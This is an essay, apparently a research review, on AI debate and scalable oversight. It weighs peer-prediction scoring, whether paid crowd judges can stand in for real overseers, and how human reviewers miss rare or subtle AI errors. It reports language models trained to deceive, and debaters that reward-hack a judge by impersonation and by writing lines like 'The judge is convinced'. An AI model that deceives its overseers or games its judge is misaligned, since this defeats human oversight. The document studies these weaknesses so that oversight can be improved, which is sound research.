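### Scoring AI systems by peer prediction

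Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to AI systems directly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a language model's answer by how much it helps a second model, called the expert, to predict the answers of other models:

$$\log \Pr(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{other answer})$$

An answer from a model that knows the solution can help the expert predict both the right answer and the mistakes others will make, whereas an uninformed answer is little help in predicting an informed one. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive and retrained it using scores from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters, which recovered most of the lost truthfulness. When a language model judged the answers directly instead,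 it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

They prove that answering honestly is the best strategy if all the models and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, but it needs a large and varied pool. For example, with four possible answers, moderate differences in belief (a combined bound of 2 in their notation) and a tolerated gain from lying of 0.1, their formula requires nearly 1,500 models and as many experts for a 95% guarantee. Their training experiment succeeded with four copies of one model, which is evidence about that setting but doesn't follow from the approximate theorem. Copies of a model are also likely to share misconceptions, and a shared misconception can predict the other answers just as well as a shared truth can.

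*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) reports more modest results for information-based scores on single items. A randomly chosen pair of faithful answers outscored a randomly chosen pair with one problematic answer 64% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At that error rate, a laboratory paying for individual answers would often reward the worse one, and it would have to average over many answers for payments to reliably follow quality.

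## Can paid crowd judges stand in for real overseers?

Researchers use these payment schemes to get careful verdicts from crowd judges who have no other reason to care about the answer. Overseers, the people responsible for checking an AI system's work in training or real use, usually do have other reasons to care. If the two groups would judge debates very differently, experiments with crowd judges are a poor guide to overseers' verdicts.

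Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the quality of human judges is a question for experiments. They describe two imaginary judges. One is biased but changes her mind when someone exposes the bias, so debate could make her verdicts fairer than she is. The other accepts misleading evidence for what she already believes and ignores the replies, so debaters who learn to win her over could become malicious. Both might read every word, so effort alone doesn't distinguish them. When OpenAI announced the paper, it said it was hiring full-time social scientists to run such experiments.

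### What an overseer has that money might imitate

An engineer might decide whether an AI agent's changes to a hospital's booking system go live. She has a stake in the outcome because she will have to repair the system if she misses a fault, and she is accountable because her manager can ask why she approved a change. She has expertise in the software and working time for reviews. She has also had repeated practice with feedback, having reviewed hundreds of earlier changes and seen which ones failed. Overseers don't always have all five of these advantages. For example, a new employee may have little expertise, and a contractor may have no stake in the outcome.

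Time is the easiest of these to buy, because researchers can pay judges for more hours. A bonus gives a judge a small stake, but a large bonus may not help much. Enke and colleagues found that a bonus larger than a month's income made students work longer but barely reduced their errors on most tasks.

Pay rules can imitate part of accountability. In *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026), people judged whether AI systems' answers were right, and more accurate judges earned more. The researchers could cut the pay of anyone who answered too fast or gave nearly every item the same rating, and three severe rule violations ended the session. These rules punish careless behaviour, but judges never have to defend a particular verdict to someone who knows the subject. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), people playing jurors earned an extra $1 for each written explanation that ranked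 among the most persuasive 30%. The bonus gives them a reason to justify their verdicts well, but a persuasive explanation can still support a wrong verdict.

A laboratory can hire experts, but it can't make a crowd judge an expert in a 15-minute session. It can pay judges to practice, but giving them feedback requires questions with known answers. Some experiments provide more feedback than real work does. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the student debaters learned the right answer after every session, which many overseers never do.

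### The argument for using crowd judges

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy. The argument that crowd judges are good enough for this comparison needs three premises:

1. A properly paid crowd judge puts in about as much effort as an overseer would.
2. Extra effort improves the accuracy of both by the same amount.
3. Whatever else separates them affects debate and consultancy equally.

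If all three premises hold, debate should lead consultancy by the same margin among overseers as among crowd judges. In the formula from the first section, an attentive reading raises the chance of a correct verdict by ½*pa*, where *p* depends on the debate and *a* on the judge's ability. The second premise therefore requires crowd judges and overseers to be equally able, which is a strong assumption. Someone who only wants to know which protocol is better needs a weaker one, that the same protocol is better for both groups.

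A defender of crowd experiments can also argue that researchers deliberately use judges who lack expertise. Julian Michael explains the reasoning in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In "sandwiching", researchers test whether non-experts using an oversight method can match experts. If they can, that is some evidence that experts using the same method could reliably judge work beyond their own ability. The crowd judge stands in for a future expert checking a more capable system. This works only if the gap between a layperson and an expert resembles the gap between an expert and a much stronger AI system, and nobody can check that yet.

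### How hard overseers work

Many of the people who label AI output are paid contractors, so a real overseer doesn't necessarily try harder than someone on Prolific. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) note in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that many firms rely on large pools of annotators. The firms check quality much as debate researchers do, by collecting several labels for each item, taking majority votes and mixing in items with known answers. Michael expects that training debaters will need as much investment in human feedback as laboratories already put into ordinary training from human ratings. Contractors would probably supply much of that feedback, so for this purpose a paid judge is a more realistic stand-in than the engineer with her hospital. An annotator who works for weeks is a closer match to these contractors than someone who judges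 one debate.

Some overseers check AI systems already in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. The people who do this evaluation may have expertise and a stake in the results, but they also have other work.

Studies of people supervising AI agents give little reason to think these supervisors are especially vigilant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants were often highly confident after missing a defect that caused no visible failure, and seeing the outcome of one round didn't correct their confidence in the next. Participants who caught a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three user studies and found that people reading an agent's step-by-step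 log missed small errors with serious effects. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. All these participants knew they were in a study, so staff with a queue of reviews might do better or worse.

Crowd judges may read more closely than some overseers. Liu and colleagues made their judges wait through each speech and dropped those who rushed. Few employers impose similar rules on an engineer who has forty changes to approve.

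### What extra time is worth to a non-expert

Even if crowd judges and overseers work equally hard, an extra ten minutes may be more useful to someone who knows the subject. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how much non-experts gain from having time.

One study began by asking 192 people on Prolific four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to the language model GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a short argument for each answer. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who only talked to it got 69% right, significantly fewer than the model, and those who also read the arguments got 73%.

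For the main experiment, the team wanted more committed people with more time, so they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork who had already completed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, a freelancer gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, gave a new probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final probability. Each freelancer did about 16 hours of research in total. The freelancers knew only that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Half of the freelancers also got a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

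Freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so the list didn't help. Sixteen hours of checking was no more accurate than accepting every answer unread, which would have scored 75%.

Researching the model's answer made the freelancers more confident in it even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Their explanations suggest this happened because many took finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes.

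Part of the problem was knowing which of the model's suggestions to follow. Experts reviewed its suggestions on the 12 questions it had got wrong and judged that only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An expert overseer could probably have picked those out and made better use of the twenty minutes. The experiment had no expert group, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That raises the combined score of person and model,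 but it gives no protection when the model is wrong about something the person doesn't know. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the figures don't show that talking more caused wrong answers.

These results are evidence against the premise that effort helps everyone equally. They are weaker evidence against debate itself, because the main experiment had no opposing debater, whose job would be to point out the contradiction that the freelancers couldn't find.

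### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

An accuracy bonus strengthens a judge's motive to be right, whichever answer that turns out to be. In motivated reasoning, a person instead favours a particular answer for reasons other than its accuracy. The engineer has a stake in a working system, but if the launch is tomorrow she also has a stake in finding nothing wrong. Recchia and colleagues give a more serious case, in which someone who must decide whether a powerful model is truthfully claiming to share human goals may work for an institution that would prefer the answer to be yes. A crowd judge reading about a stolen necklace doesn't care who took it, and in this respect she may be a better judge than many overseers.

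To study judges who do care about the topic, Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people on Prolific about their beliefs and picked 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptics. The claims came from a set of 121 that other researchers had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of questioning GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which played the debaters and the consultants.

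| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct before and after | 64.2%, 71.1% | 62.0%, 69.0% |
| Consultancy, correct before and after | 63.4%, 55.9% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| Debate's lead afterwards | 15.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Correct when the consultant argued for the truth | 86% | 82% |
| Correct when the consultant argued for the falsehood | 29% | 47% |

The last two rows combine the study's separate figures for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer.

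Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, but this was because mainstream judges were much more likely to believe a consultant who was arguing for a falsehood. The sceptics seem to have been somewhat sceptical of the consultant too. If the sessions were independent, a difference this large between the two leads would arise by chance about one time in ten. Each judge did several sessions, so the evidence is weaker than that.

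The study isn't a strong test of motivated reasoning, because the sceptics' first answers were nearly as accurate as the other group's. Their general views evidently had little effect on how they judged specific claims. Judges were also willing to change their minds, and switched to the consultant's side in 60% of the sessions where it opposed their first answer. Debate led judges away from correct answers less often. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

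Debate may help judges less when they already hold strong opinions. It led consultancy by 20 points among judges who had little confidence in their first answer, but by only 7 among those who were 70% to 100% confident. Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped less confident judges more, by about four points, though that difference could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, an experienced overseer with firm views would gain less from debate than a crowd judge without them.

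The judges' stated confidence was also little or no better than always answering 50%. Measured by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better, debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

### When the adviser is usually right

In all these comparisons, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, but overseers usually deal with systems that are right much more often. Recchia and colleagues instead used open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

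The COVID-19 study shows how much this could matter. Taking both groups together, consultancy judges were right in 83.9% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37.4% of those where it argued for the falsehood. If the consultant were right a share *r* of the time and judges responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

$$0.839\,r + 0.374\,(1-r)$$

Consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy if the adviser were right about 70% of the time (*r* ≈ 0.70). With an adviser that was right 75% of the time, like GPT-4 in the freelancers' experiment, consultancy would be slightly more accurate than debate, at 72.3%. Judges who knew the adviser's record would probably trust it more, which would bring their accuracy closer to 75%.

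Overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of mistakes judges make. Suppose judges check 100 answers, of which 25 are wrong, and debate judges are right 70% of the time whichever answer the system favours. Debate judges would accept about 8 wrong answers and reject about 22 right ones, while consultancy judges would accept about 16 wrong answers and reject about 12 right ones. A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers would still choose debate. The premise that the remaining differences affect both protocols equally fails here, because a more realistic error rate raises consultancy's accuracy much more than debate's.

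### The judges in debate studies

The published comparisons used very different people, and it is tempting to read the effect of the judges straight off the results.

| Study | Judges | Verdicts per judge | Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | About 22 in all | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | Same pool | As above | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
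| Khan and colleagues | 21 screened annotators | About 45 | Language models | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 crowd judges chosen for their views | About 13 | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | One-session crowd judges | 1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

In four of the five rows, debate leads by nine or ten points, whether the judges were competitive debaters or strangers with one session each. This gives some support for using crowd judges, but the estimates are rough. The lead Carro and colleagues measured could plausibly be from −6 to 24 points, and the range for Rahman and colleagues is about 4 to 16.

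The tasks also differed. The first two teams hid a story from the judge, while the last two used claims about the real world that judges might already have known about. The COVID-19 comparison may not have had the same judges for debate and consultancy. Its judges averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, and since there were 448 of each, only about 51 of the 68 can have judged debates. The debaters may matter more than the judges, since debate's lead in the study by Michael and colleagues disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, although the judges came from the same pool.

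Accuracy after debate ranges from 58% to 88% across these studies, and Liu and colleagues' judges, who each took part in one session, were right only about half the time. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments helped neither crowd workers nor selected freelancers, but their judges could open the story. A crowd judge's score is therefore a poor estimate of an overseer's, even if debate's lead over consultancy is similar for both. To test this, researchers would need to give the same transcripts to several kinds of judge, which none of these teams did.

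Researchers can also recruit people who resemble the group they want to study. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* recruited participants to represent American jurors. It recruited on a Sunday so people with weekday jobs could take part, and it excluded anyone with more than 1,000 completed studies because full-time crowd workers might be unrepresentative. It also rejected 9 of 212 participants for using AI, which was banned. A laboratory studying code reviewers could recruit working programmers.

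### What no payment reproduces

**Rare errors.** In most debate experiments, each of the two answers is equally likely to be right, but a real overseer may see few wrong answers. Suppose she checks 1,000 answers from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, and she is right 88% of the time, like the judges in the debates run by Khan and colleagues. She would reject about 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 118 of the 980 right ones, so 87% of her objections would be mistaken. If she approved everything, she would be right 98% of the time, so an accuracy bonus would give her almost no reason to read. Even judging every answer correctly would raise her chance of a fifty-cent bonus by only two percentage points, which is worth one cent, or two seconds of work at $18 an hour.

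People also miss things more often when they are rare. In an experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of those. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting magnifies a mistake that most people make.

Epping and colleagues ran contests on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. The top twelve in each contest shared $125, and the 290 participants they analysed had each judged at least 200 images. One-fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. When the images with known answers had the same mix, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but labelled more healthy cells as cancerous. The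 balanced mix may have changed the incentive as well as people's expectations, because prizes depended on performance on the known images. If only a fifth of those are cancerous, a participant can get 80% right by always answering "healthy".

Researchers corrected much of the remaining bias afterwards by asking some participants for probabilities, then using the images with known answers to work out how far the crowd's averages were too low. With the realistic mix, majority votes from nine people's yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine adjusted probabilities and then correcting the averages cut this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A laboratory could do the same with debate verdicts if it had enough debates with known answers.

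A debate always contains a wrong answer, so the judge isn't looking for rare errors as long as she can't tell which answer the AI system favours. If she knows which debater is defending the system's own answer, and that such answers are nearly always right, she is again looking for rare errors.

An overseer may review AI output all day, and attention can fade fast. The judges recruited by Khan and colleagues averaged over 30 hours each, but over nine weeks, which is less than four hours a week. Liu and colleagues needed people for 15 minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who had just seen an obvious failure resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

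The workload also depends heavily on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists this kind of work among its open problems. An auditor may see "a stream of data which is nearly all fine", and the institute wants ways to sustain her attention. It also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth the loss of training data, and whether raters' confidence or discussions with each other could improve the result, but none of its example problems is about pay.

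**Debaters trained against the judge.** Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use manipulative styles. They acknowledge that they didn't study whether debaters would learn such styles in training. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a single adviser more convincing without making it more accurate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that its judge, a language model, became less accurate as training went on. A debater training without an opponent learned to impersonate others and to write comments such as "The judge is convinced". A deliberately weakened judge was less accurate from the start, but letting the first debater answer the opponent's reply raised its accuracy close to that of the stronger judge without the extra turn. The weaker judge's verdicts then got worse at about the same rate as the stronger judge's. If people behave like this,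 crowd judges would start out less accurate than expert overseers, but their accuracy would fall at a similar rate as the debaters trained. Carro and colleagues credit the work with the first evidence that training by debate reduces this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary training from AI feedback. Experiments with untrained debaters could therefore understate debate's advantage over a single adviser.

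Paying judges more can't reproduce this, because the change has to come from the debaters. A laboratory would have to retrain them repeatedly on human verdicts and bring in new judges after each round, so it could tell whether the debaters had become more deceptive or the old judges had become tired.
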